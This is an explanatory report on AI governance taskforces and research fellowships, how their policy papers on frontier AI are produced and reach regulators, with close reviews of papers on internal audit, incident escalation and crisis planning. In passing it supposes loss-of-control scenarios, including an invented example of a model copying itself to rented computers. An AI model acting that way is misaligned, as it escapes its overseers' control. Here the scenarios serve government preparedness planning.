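# AI governance taskforces and policy research groups: how their analysis is made, how it reaches regulators and how to judge its influence

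## What are AI governance taskforces, and why do regulators use outside analysis?

An AI governance taskforce is a time-limited programme in which small teams, often unpaid and part-time, write policy research on artificial intelligence. Most of this research concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The teams write for the officials and legislators who set the rules for developers of these models. These taskforces have no official standing. No government appoints their members or has to read their papers, and the teams disband when the programme ends.

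Arcadia Impact, a non-profit organisation, runs one such programme, in which participants work eight hours a week on twelve-week projects guided by outside experts (Arcadia Impact, 2026). Its call for applicants also describes the position as an "unpaid research fellowship". Labels overlap like this across the field, so they are less useful than knowing who does the work, on what terms, and what they produce.

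| Type of group | Who does the work | Terms | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance taskforce | Small teams, mostly people with other jobs | Weeks to months, part-time, often unpaid | A paper or brief | Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce |
| Research fellowship | One researcher with a supervisor | Fixed term, usually paid | A research project at an institute | The fellowship of GovAI, a British research centre |
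| Placement fellowship | An expert inside a legislature or agency | Fixed term, with pay or support from the programme | Daily staff work, such as memos and drafts | TechCongress, which puts technologists in the offices of members of Congress |
| Student research group | Students and other trainees | Part of a course | Policy studies and comments | The policy clinic of the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington |
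| Permanent think tank | Salaried staff | Open-ended | Papers, events, advice | The Foundation for American Innovation in Washington |

Placement fellows work in the offices that develop bills, but they seldom publish anything that outsiders can check. Taskforces do publish, but then have to get their work to those offices themselves. Think tanks last long enough for officials to know whom to call, and many have an established political outlook. Some organisations fit more than one category. The Foundation for American Innovation also runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. That fellowship trains people who already work in Congress or the administration, so it is neither a research post nor a placement.

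### Official taskforces

Governments also set up taskforces, which are possible readers of outside analysis rather than sources of it. The best known, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), was part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it does any department's. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, called it "a start-up inside government" whose job was to build a team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

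According to Hogarth's first progress report, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience, when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven weeks later the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them, though summing years is a crude measure, as Hogarth partly concedes. To move that fast, the taskforce relied heavily on outside expertise from its first weeks. It formed partnerships with ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous capabilities, and with the security firm Trail of Bits. It also took the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project on secondment, a temporary loan of staff. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, and then the AI Security Institute.

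American state legislatures use the name "task force" for study committees. Kentucky's Legislative Research Commission established its Artificial Intelligence Task Force on 30 May 2025, and the co-chairs, Bledsoe and Bray, sent their findings to the legislature's leaders that November in *Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2025). Kansas Health Institute's *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (2026) describes a non-voting task force in Kansas meant to build legislators' knowledge. Such task forces tend to have little formal power. One bill in Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) would let a task force examine the regulation of AI and report to the legislature, but not make or enforce rules. A volunteer group could do almost as much, but the legislature has asked for the task force's report and expects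 to receive it.

Official bodies also run short of what outside groups offer. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five of them before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. Members in that first round described making decisions with whatever knowledge, capacity and time they had. Nine interviews in one state can't show how common this is, but their account fits what Hogarth found in London.

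Two other kinds of task force do different work. President Trump created an AI Litigation Task Force by executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative association of state lawmakers, has policy task forces with members from government and business. They have approved several model AI policies, according to MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings*. These task forces supply ready-made text, so they compete with the research groups.

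### Who uses the analysis, and for what

Public bodies want four things from outside: facts, options, draft text, and a check on what companies claim. The mix depends on the body.

Legislators' offices often start without a specific policy in mind. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him with the same problem, "my boss wants to do something on AI", and no further direction. These staff need basic facts and then a short list of things the member could do. Draft text becomes useful once the member has picked one. A ministry has its own civil servants and lawyers to do the drafting, so it has more use for a set of options, with their costs and likely objections, before the minister commits to one.

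Regulators usually work from an existing law. They must decide what it requires of a particular model or company, so they need technical facts and wording precise enough to enforce. Standards bodies write the technical specifications that companies follow and regulators refer to. Their committees work almost exclusively on the text of these specifications, so a proposed definition or test procedure helps them much more than an essay on why testing matters.

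An AI security institute tests models itself to check companies' accounts of their own products, so it wants test methods and people who can run them. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop such tests, since otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Other users of outside analysis also need to check what companies tell them, but most lack the means to do so. Hammond gives the example of the chip maker Nvidia, which has many experts on chips but also a direct commercial interest in the rules on selling them. A congressional office that asks Nvidia about export rules may get accurate facts, but it can't easily tell what Nvidia left out.

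### Why Congress looks outside

Senator Edward Bartlett made a similar complaint in 1963, when he objected that congressional committees too often took expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. He was worried about the executive branch, which had scientific advisers while Congress had none of its own. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to supply independent advice.

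*The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, itself a support agency of Congress, describes how OTA was designed. A committee chair, OTA's governing board, or its director in consultation with the board could request an assessment. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, with equal numbers from the two parties. The law required executive agencies to give OTA the information it requested. From 1985 OTA could employ up to 143 staff, and it also used many contractors. Its assessments informed debate without recommending a specific policy, so in the terms above they provided facts and options.

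Over 23 years the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 publications. The Congressional Research Service's count includes full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, though Transformer calls them reports. OTA's *The OTA Legacy* explains that two sister agencies, the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service, mainly evaluated programmes already under way and answered questions quickly, respectively. OTA took on the longer technical studies.

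Congress defunded the office in 1995, during a wider push for smaller government, and it closed that September. Its last full budget was $21.3 million. Critics mainly argued that it duplicated work that universities, the National Academies and the other agencies could do. They also said that OTA was too slow for the pace of legislation, and some saw bias in its reports. A twelve-week taskforce answers the complaint about speed, but unlike OTA, it has no committee requesting its paper, no bipartisan board backing it and no agency required to supply the data.

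Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final spending act left the money out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken on the work instead. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then set up a dedicated science team. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team had 49 staff in 2019 and was projected to have 175 in 2025, and it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but doesn't fully replace OTA.

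GAO's own figures give some support to that verdict. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by GAO's acting head (Brown, 2026), lists 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title. Five of these deal with applications such as drug development and the modelling of natural hazards, and the other three with generative AI. None of the titles refers to catastrophic risk or the testing of frontier models, the subjects on which taskforces concentrate. The science team has also grown while GAO as a whole has shrunk. Brown's request would pay for 3,210 full-time posts across GAO, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Congressional committees also have 33 percent fewer staff than in 1994, according to R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*.

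Kosar argues that Congress could fix the shortage itself, since it has the constitutional authority to make its support agencies any size it likes and the cost would be tiny next to federal spending. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that a modern OTA would cost close to $100 million a year. Voters tend to believe that Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians argue for more. On this view the shortage is a political choice, and Kosar sees outside fellowships as evidence of Congress's weakness. Free outside help may also let Congress put off hiring, though that would be hard to show.

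Companies also offer help. In the year before Transformer published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million, though not all of Google's and Meta's spending was on AI. Company briefings reach the same staff who call Hammond. Research groups depend on their independence to get those staff's attention, so their funding is contentious. Critics have said that fellowships like TechCongress and Horizon, which also places experts in federal agencies, too often have links to the industry.

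### The load on the states, and the British alternative

State legislators have to judge far more AI bills than Congress does, and neither OTA nor GAO was set up to serve them. MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, lists 635 AI-related state bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. For 2026, Transformer reports 1,346 bills in 48 states, while Engine, a startup advocacy group, reports more than 1,500 in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

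The totals depend heavily on which bills are counted. MultiState includes bills on driverless vehicles and facial recognition, budget items, and bills that only create a task force, so frontier AI can account for only part of its total. Only 145 of the 1,208 bills in 2025, about 12 percent, became law, but someone in a legislator's office still has to form a view on many of the bills that fail.

Britain instead hired its own technical staff. The AI Security Institute, the successor to Hogarth's taskforce, has more than 100 of them and a budget of £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before their release. The government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete with AI companies for staff. Several of its leaders came from those companies, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team.

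The two cases differ somewhat because OTA served legislators, while the British institute serves ministers in a system where civil servants do much of the policy work that Congress does in the United States. Germany is a closer comparison because it kept its parliamentary office for technology assessment. That office published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that a permanent body need not be as slow as OTA's critics said.

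Britain still uses outside researchers after hiring its own specialists. The institute has more than £15 million to give in research grants and works with many external teams, and one of the experts guiding a project in Arcadia Impact's summer 2026 programme works there. In-house specialists may even make outside work more useful, because they can tell a good paper from a bad one. An office with no specialist has to judge a paper by the author's reputation or by whether the conclusion suits the member.

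### From question to decision

Outside analysis starts with a question, becomes a paper, reaches a government by some route and informs a decision, and it can fail at any of these four stages. The question has to be one that an official will face soon, and the answer has to arrive while the official can still influence the outcome. The paper has to be correct and in a form its user can work with, such as a list of options for a ministry or a clause for a standards committee. It then has to reach that user, for example through a reply to a consultation (a formal invitation by a public body to send written views), a briefing, or an author who takes a job in government.

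A paper's effect on an official's decision is the hardest thing to observe, because the official will also have heard from companies, colleagues and rival groups, and may have decided before the paper arrived. Most groups count their own papers, meetings and placements, but these counts don't measure that effect.

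## How does a part-time team produce a policy paper in twelve weeks?

Arcadia Impact settles on a question and finds an expert adviser before it recruits volunteers to do the research. This saves time, because a team with twelve weeks can't spend three of them looking for a topic. It also means the volunteers mostly answer questions that somebody else chose.

Each project has an adviser, who helps set the question and comments on drafts, and a research team lead. The lead's duties include developing the question with the adviser, according to Arcadia Impact's job advertisement *Research Team Leads (x4)* (2025). The call for applicants then gives the project's title and the adviser's name. Arcadia Impact (2026) listed five projects for its winter cohort, and its summer call added six.

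| 2026 cohort | Project | Adviser | Adviser's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | The phases in which an AI incident emerges | Sean McGregor | AI Incident Database |
| Winter | Using publicly available intelligence to spot loss of control over AI | Tommy Shaffer Shane | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Winter | Testing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on loss of control | Henry Papadatos | SaferAI |
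| Winter | Red lines for dangerous capabilities, by way of the network of AI safety institutes | Su Cizem | The Future Society |
| Winter | Severity thresholds for an international response to AI incidents | Caio Machado | The Future Society |
| Summer | Risk scenarios for governments | Elizabeth Dearden-Williams | UK AI Security Institute |
| Summer | How companies can manage what they know about incidents under legal constraints | Sean McGregor | AI Incident Database |
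| Summer | Red lines in the legislation of middle powers | Caio Machado | The Future Society |
| Summer | Whether a weak international treaty is better than none | José Villalobos | Future of Life Institute |
| Summer | Testing AI agents for military command and control | Heather Frase | Virginia Tech National Security Institute |
| Summer | Safety reviews as a way to build shared understanding | Robin Bloomfield | City University, London |

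Nine people advised these eleven projects, and several of the questions are close to the adviser's own work. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm linked to AI, and both of his projects are about incidents. An adviser like this knows which questions are still open and who is waiting for an answer. But a problem that nobody in the advisers' circle works on will probably not be chosen as a project.

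The research question can still change once work begins. The summer call was for a study of how middle powers could legislate red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross. That project seems to have become *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a survey of governance. The less ambitious goal is sensible if nobody has yet collected the existing rules.

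### Recruiting the team

The programme wants people with established careers who would like to move into AI governance. Its call for autumn 2026, reproduced on a listings site in *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce 2026* (Ogar, 2026), describes a three-stage selection process. Applicants first send a CV and short written answers, which the organisers use to judge their motivation, their knowledge of frontier AI risk and how well their expertise would transfer. Shortlisted applicants then receive the project briefs, apply to the ones that fit them best and complete a short written task on the topic. The last stage is a remote interview.

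Arcadia Impact doesn't ask these applicants for a writing sample at any stage, though it did ask people who applied to lead teams in 2025 for one. This makes sense because the programme recruits participants for their knowledge of law, economics, engineering or another field, and relies on the lead to turn their drafts into one paper.

The call also requires applicants to be committed to a career reducing catastrophic and systemic risks from frontier AI, and it rules out general AI risk, corporate compliance and AI ethics. A team selected this way can start work without first debating whether frontier AI is dangerous, but it is less likely to include anyone who would question that premise in a draft.

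Each team has four research associates, plus the lead and the adviser. In 2025 Arcadia Impact offered leads £30 to £40 an hour to run one or two teams, allocate the work, edit the outputs and help with the research where needed. The format has varied a little. In 2024–25 the taskforce ran a version with an Australian partner, and Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* records seven fellows, two papers and one research manager for both groups.

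### What 96 hours allow

A participant who works eight hours a week for twelve weeks puts in 96 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. Four participants put in 384 hours, compared with 480 for one full-time researcher working 40 hours a week over the same period. The team's total doesn't include the lead's paid time or the adviser's comments, and some participants surely work more than the minimum.

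Two hours a week of calls and messages would take up a quarter of each person's 96 hours, leaving 72 for reading, writing and revising. That is enough time for each person to learn one narrow subject reasonably well, but not for all four to master the whole topic.

Teams usually give each person a chapter. Participants can then work in parallel, at whatever hours their jobs allow, and a busy week for one of them doesn't stop the others. But each chapter depends mainly on one person's reading, and the lead has to catch contradictions between chapters when little time remains. Some teams divide the work by task instead. For *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), from the summer cohort, one author wrote the original draft while four others collected the sources and carried out the assessments.

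The shortage of hours also favours documents over interviews. A volunteer can read a statute or a company's safety policy late in the evening, while an interview requires an introduction, an appointment and written-up notes. However, a team that works only from documents might miss what companies leave out of their published policies, which interviews could uncover. Both papers below rely on published material.

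### The internal audit paper

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divided *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* by chapter in this way. An internal audit unit checks whether its organisation's controls and risk management work, and it reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies have long had one, but frontier AI developers mostly commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates. The team found little evidence that anyone checks the organisation as a whole, including how staff use its unreleased models.

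The topic came from the field of the team's adviser, Aidan Homewood, a researcher at GovAI. Ulster University, where Adam Buick belongs to the Centre for Legal Technology, described the project while it was under way as building on earlier work by Homewood and Jonas Freund, who is also a GovAI researcher. Homewood gave feedback while the team shaped its research question, and his comments on the drafts helped make several sections clearer and more accurate. The authors thank him but don't list him as a co-author, and they take responsibility for any remaining errors.

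Francesca Gomez, the team lead, conceived the study, supervised it and was its lead editor. The other four authors each drafted the section on one question.

| Question | Who drafted the section | Options compared |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks should the auditors examine? | Leah Ferentinos | Risks in the model, in the systems around it, or in the company's governance |
| Who should do the auditing? | Elley Lee | The company's own staff, an outside firm, or a mixture |
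| How often? | Adam Buick | Yearly, every three or six months, when something goes wrong, or continuously |
| What may the auditors see? | Haelee Kim | Policies and organisation charts, internal reports, interviews and incident records, or technical material such as logs and code |

On the first question, the paper finds that auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger. This kind of audit also needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills for this and can tell whether the company would notice an attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits examine board oversight and who may approve a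 release. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach but still left known weaknesses unpatched. The paper concludes that each level of audit needs the others.

Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Employees know the systems and can examine secret material without it leaving the building, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to the company's most sensitive material and may want to sell the same client other services. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and by 2024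 did most of the work in-house.

They recommend a yearly audit as the baseline, with shorter intervals for the riskiest areas, above all after a serious incident. They also cite an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that rate a company could release three models between yearly audits, so the baseline looks weak for anything that changes with the model. A rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks, could cover some of the gap, though it gives more limited assurance than a full audit.

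Auditors who can see logs, code and test results reach better-founded conclusions, but each additional person with access makes a leak or theft more likely. The team describes several ways to reduce this risk, such as tiers of access, a secure room for inspecting material, and permissions that expire.

Many of these comparisons rest on the team's high, medium or low ratings for cost, friction and security risk. The team drew the ratings from the literature and from practice in other industries, so a developer would still have to work out its own costs.

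The team wrote mainly for frontier developers deciding whether and how to set up internal audit, but also had regulators in mind. The EU's Code of Practice describes how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The commitment doesn't specify who does the assessing, and the team hoped to inform the guidance on that point. The gap was well chosen because the duty already existed and companies needed a way to meet it. An official who wanted to use the paper would still have to draft the requirement, because the paper gives companies a set of choices rather than wording a regulator could adopt.

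According to Ulster University, the taskforce aimed to publish its preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in December 2025. Gomez and her team released theirs that month.

### The incident escalation paper

Gomez led another team in the winter of 2026, with Caio Machado of The Future Society as adviser. The team asked when an AI incident should trigger an international response, and whether existing laws would catch the incidents that matter. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists Machado as a co-author, whereas the audit paper credits Homewood only in its acknowledgements. An adviser's role can therefore differ a good deal between projects, and a reader has to check the author list and the acknowledgements to see what it was.

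The team began with laws on AI and with older reporting systems in health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. From these it collected 27 considerations that might matter when someone decides whether to escalate. It dropped some and merged others until it had eight criteria, and arranged these as a sequence of questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often do?
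3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a scale of five levels?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
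7. Has it done irreversible damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness which others share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, assessors escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. Otherwise they go through the rest of the list and then escalate, send an alert, or take no international action. The idea of escalating at once comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.

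The team then tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. In one of the escalated cases, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made non-consensual sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate only level 2 or 3 for severity, but the team reports that the case passed the severity threshold because the fourth criterion let them assess the total harm from all the images.

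This result is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper. When the authors applied detailed descriptions of each severity level, the Grok case reached level 3 in several categories of harm but never reached level 4, the threshold. They attribute this to a fault in the severity scale, which has no way to add up harms of different kinds. That criticism is fair, but it also means the escalation depended on their judgement as well as the written criteria. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

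The most useful findings concern particular laws. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. A developer might detect the theft immediately but never learn what the thieves did with the model. Another threshold in the law is serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could meet neither condition. The EU's AI Act also mostly requires companies to report only after harm has occurred.

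Gomez and colleagues propose a different approach for ongoing harms with no clear beginning or end, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. Banks accept some level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. Regulators could likewise ask AI companies to report an abnormal rise in a known harm, but would first need agreed definitions and continuous data from the companies. A legislator could act on some of these findings more directly than on the audit paper, for instance by removing the condition that a theft of weights must first cause harm.

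The winter cohort started at the end of January, so its twelve weeks ran until late April. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) then summarised the research on the forum LessWrong on 12 May and referred to a longer preprint. The team also prepared a short paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, whose programme lists it. The versions differ in content as well as length. Arcadia Impact's post describes three weaknesses in existing rules and mentions continuing harms only among the next steps. The workshop paper treats continuing harms as a fourth weakness and develops the proposal about limits.

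The workshop also gave the team comments from anonymous reviewers, which a preprint alone would not have done, and the authors thank the reviewers for suggestions that improved the paper. They also disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help with writing and editing, and state that the analysis is their own. Each author had 96 hours, so help with drafting could free a useful amount of time for the research.

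### GovAI's full-time fellowship

GovAI's fellowship also lasts three months, but its fellows work full-time and choose their own topics. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a supervised research project, seminars and sessions with experts. According to GovAI's job advertisement *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, fellows spend the first two weeks choosing a topic, with advice from a supervisor and a research manager, and the other ten weeks researching it. They also discuss unfinished work with each other at regular meetings.

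At 40 hours a week, one person at GovAI has 80 hours to find a question and 400 to answer it, minus time spent in seminars. A taskforce team starts with its question mostly settled and has 384 hours. The two programmes therefore put nearly the same amount of work into a project, but GovAI gives it all to one person, who can follow a difficult argument from beginning to end. The taskforce splits it among four people, who may know four professions but each have much less time to think about how the parts fit together.

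A fellow who chooses a topic freely may find a problem that no institution has noticed, or may spend ten weeks on something that no official needs. GovAI now also has an Applied Track for work other than traditional research, such as communications or running events, and that track seems to have moved towards Arcadia Impact's method. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* promised projects of the fellows' choice, though some of that summer's projects came from partners such as the UK AI Security Institute. In the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the projects come from GovAI or its partners.

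Competition for places at GovAI is severe, with 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. Its annual report puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the section on training. The larger figure fits the report's other numbers better. GovAI describes 81 as an increase of 125 percent on 2024, which implies exactly 36 fellows that year, while 74 would not give a whole number. It also plans for about 100 fellows in 2026 and describes this as growth of nearly 25 percent, which is close to the 23 percent increase from 81 but well below the 35 percent increase from 74.

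The report doesn't explain the lower number. The director refers to people in the "full-time" programme, so he may have left out a few who weren't full-time, but that is a guess. With 81 fellows, GovAI had about one place for every 220 applications.

### Working without pay

Arcadia Impact pays the team leads but not the four participants who do most of the research. At the leads' 2025 rate, one participant's 96 hours would cost £2,880 to £3,840, and a team's 384 hours £11,520 to £15,360. Paying teams of four for all eleven projects in the winter and summer of 2026 would have cost roughly £127,000 to £169,000. By comparison, GovAI, which counts its fellows' pay among its staff costs, spent $11.9 million in 2025.

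Eight hours a week is a full working day, which someone with a good salary and free weekends can give up for three months. It is much harder for someone with two jobs or small children to care for, and close to impossible for someone who would have to take unpaid leave. Unpaid work can also suit some professions better than others. Ulster University publicised Buick's part in the audit project as a contribution by its law centre, and academics generally benefit from publications. An engineer or a civil servant may get no such credit from an employer.

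The organisers present the unpaid work as part of a career-change programme. They designed it to fit around existing commitments, so that participants can try out a new field and leave with a publication and some contacts. The work is remote and open to people anywhere, and a listing, *AI Governance Taskforce Program (Winter 2026)*, says no visa is necessary. GovAI's fellowship is paid, but it requires three months of full-time work, and its 2025 cohorts met in London and Washington. A lawyer in Nairobi with a family to support might well manage eight unpaid hours a week at home but be unable to leave her job for a paid fellowship abroad.

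This is a good argument for part-time, remote work, but it doesn't show that the work has to be unpaid. Arcadia Impact could keep the same hours and offer a stipend to those who need one, if it found the money. The programme currently draws on people who already have an income and some spare time, and they write the papers that officials read.

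## How far can a regulator rely on the result?

An official reading a taskforce paper can seldom repeat the research, but can usually see how the team did it. Three papers from Arcadia Impact's summer 2026 cohort, all posted in August, are good test cases because their methods differ so much. One team rated the capabilities governments would need in an AI crisis, another mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, and a third examined how armed forces test AI agents.

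### Preparing for a crisis without predicting it

Governments usually plan for emergencies by ranking them by estimated likelihood and damage, then preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, nobody can rank AI risks well because experts disagree too widely about what is coming. The team instead asks which abilities would help a government across many different crises. Planners in American defence and homeland security already work this way.

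The result depends heavily on which crises go into the set. The team cites an American list of fifteen planning scenarios. Twelve were about terrorism, which tilted the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. To limit such bias, the team took four classes of AI threat (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats) and chose three either-or questions for each. For cyber threats, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without a human's approval. The team looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers in a class. Where several fitted, it chose the more severe.

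Four classes would give 32 scenarios if every combination had one. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations presumably have no scenario. The grid also guarantees variety only on the questions the team chose. None of them covers how fast the crisis unfolds, even though a government with an hour to respond needs different things from one with a month.

In this method, a capability pairs a government action with its target, such as containing or cutting off a model's deployment. The team took four targets from earlier research on the AI supply chain, added seven more, and ended up with 65 capabilities. For each capability in each scenario, an assessor writes down reasons, then answers five questions.

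| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without preparing for it? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, for lack of a realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
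| Externalities | What harm would its use cause? | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people the crisis hardly threatened) |

Timing can change the answers, since cutting off a model does more good on the first day of a crisis than on the tenth. Assessors therefore divide each scenario into moments and look for the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and its action could reach the target. To judge each capability on its own, they also assume that capabilities normally used earlier in the response are missing and that later ones are in place.

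The team calculates the share of scenarios in which a capability meets a set of conditions, called a decision rule. It never adds the scores into a total. A government picks the rule that suits its priorities.

| Rule | When a scenario counts in the capability's favour |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The capability is applicable, with effectiveness of 2 or 3 and externalities of 1 or 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness is 3 and externalities are 1 or 2 |
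| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness is 2 or 3 and externalities are 1 |
| Load-bearing | The capability is necessary, with effectiveness of 2 or 3 |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios with the highest of three severity ratings, "existential" |

These definitions appear with the paper's results, but an earlier footnote describes a similar "insurance" rule that also counts scenarios with the middle severity rating. Anyone reusing the method should state which version they mean. None of the five rules uses the answers to the deployability question, which the team uses separately to see which capabilities a government would have to build in advance.

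### A worked example

Suppose assessors have rated three capabilities in four scenarios, all invented for this example. E stands for effectiveness and X for externalities. N marks a capability that the response requires.

| Capability | Criminals use a model to attack hospitals | A model copies itself to rented computers | A chatbot helps a group to make a pathogen | Officials use a private model to rig an election |
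|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lead agency | E2, X1 | E2, X1, N | E2, X1 | E1, X1 |
| Warn the public | E2, X1 | E1, X2 | E2, X2, N | E2, X3, N |
| Cut off public access to the model | E3, X3, N | E3, X2, N | E2, X3, N | Not applicable |

Cutting off the model would stop the attack on hospitals, hence E3. It would also hurt thousands of uninvolved businesses that use the same model, hence X3. In the election scenario, the officials run a private model, so there is no public access to cut off.

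Naming a lead agency passes the no-regret rule in the first three of the four scenarios, for a result of 0.75. It fails in the election scenario, where it achieves almost nothing. Warning the public passes in two scenarios (0.5). The cut-off passes in only one (0.25), because its externalities disqualify it in the hospital and pathogen scenarios.

Under the load-bearing rule, a capability passes in a scenario if the response would fail without it, regardless of externalities. The cut-off now passes in three scenarios (0.75), the public warning in two (0.5) and the lead agency in one (0.25). This reverses the earlier order, although the ratings are the same.

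A single rating can also change the ranking. If another assessor rated the hospital cut-off X2, its no-regret result would rise to 0.5, the same as the public warning's. With 28 scenarios, one rating changes a result by less than four percentage points, so the ranking is steadier. But two assessors who disagree about what counts as X3 will probably disagree in many scenarios.

### What survives from the pilot

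The team's own ratings mostly did not produce such a reversal. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing a model's deployment ranked first, meeting the conditions in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met them in 4 percent. The team suggests that, if the overall pattern holds up, a government could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

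But the rules overlap by definition, which weakens that inference. Any scenario that counts under decisive-only or do-no-harm also counts under no-regret, and any that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. Even random ratings would tend to produce some agreement between the rules.

The larger problem is the small number of ratings. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It attributes this to a shortage of person-hours, which is plausible because the volunteers had about 96 hours each. Pairing all 65 capabilities with the 28 scenarios gives 1,820 combinations, and the pilot covered at most 364 of them, or a fifth. The team calls its collection of assessments "arguably underpowered".

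*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this sort of gap with a six-sided die that has three sides hidden. The visible sides are one star and two blanks, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, depending on the hidden sides. The 52 unrated capabilities are like those hidden sides. A capability that came first among the thirteen rated ones could rank anywhere from 1st to 53rd among all 65.

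An official therefore shouldn't use the ranking, which the team itself treats as tentative, and the same caution applies to the more dramatic results. The ratings suggest that all but one of the thirteen capabilities would need preparation, and that some loss-of-control scenarios require twelve of them at once, so a government with only some of the twelve might be no better off than one with none. Those findings come from the same few assessors, who had to guess how well a government would perform in situations that no government has faced.

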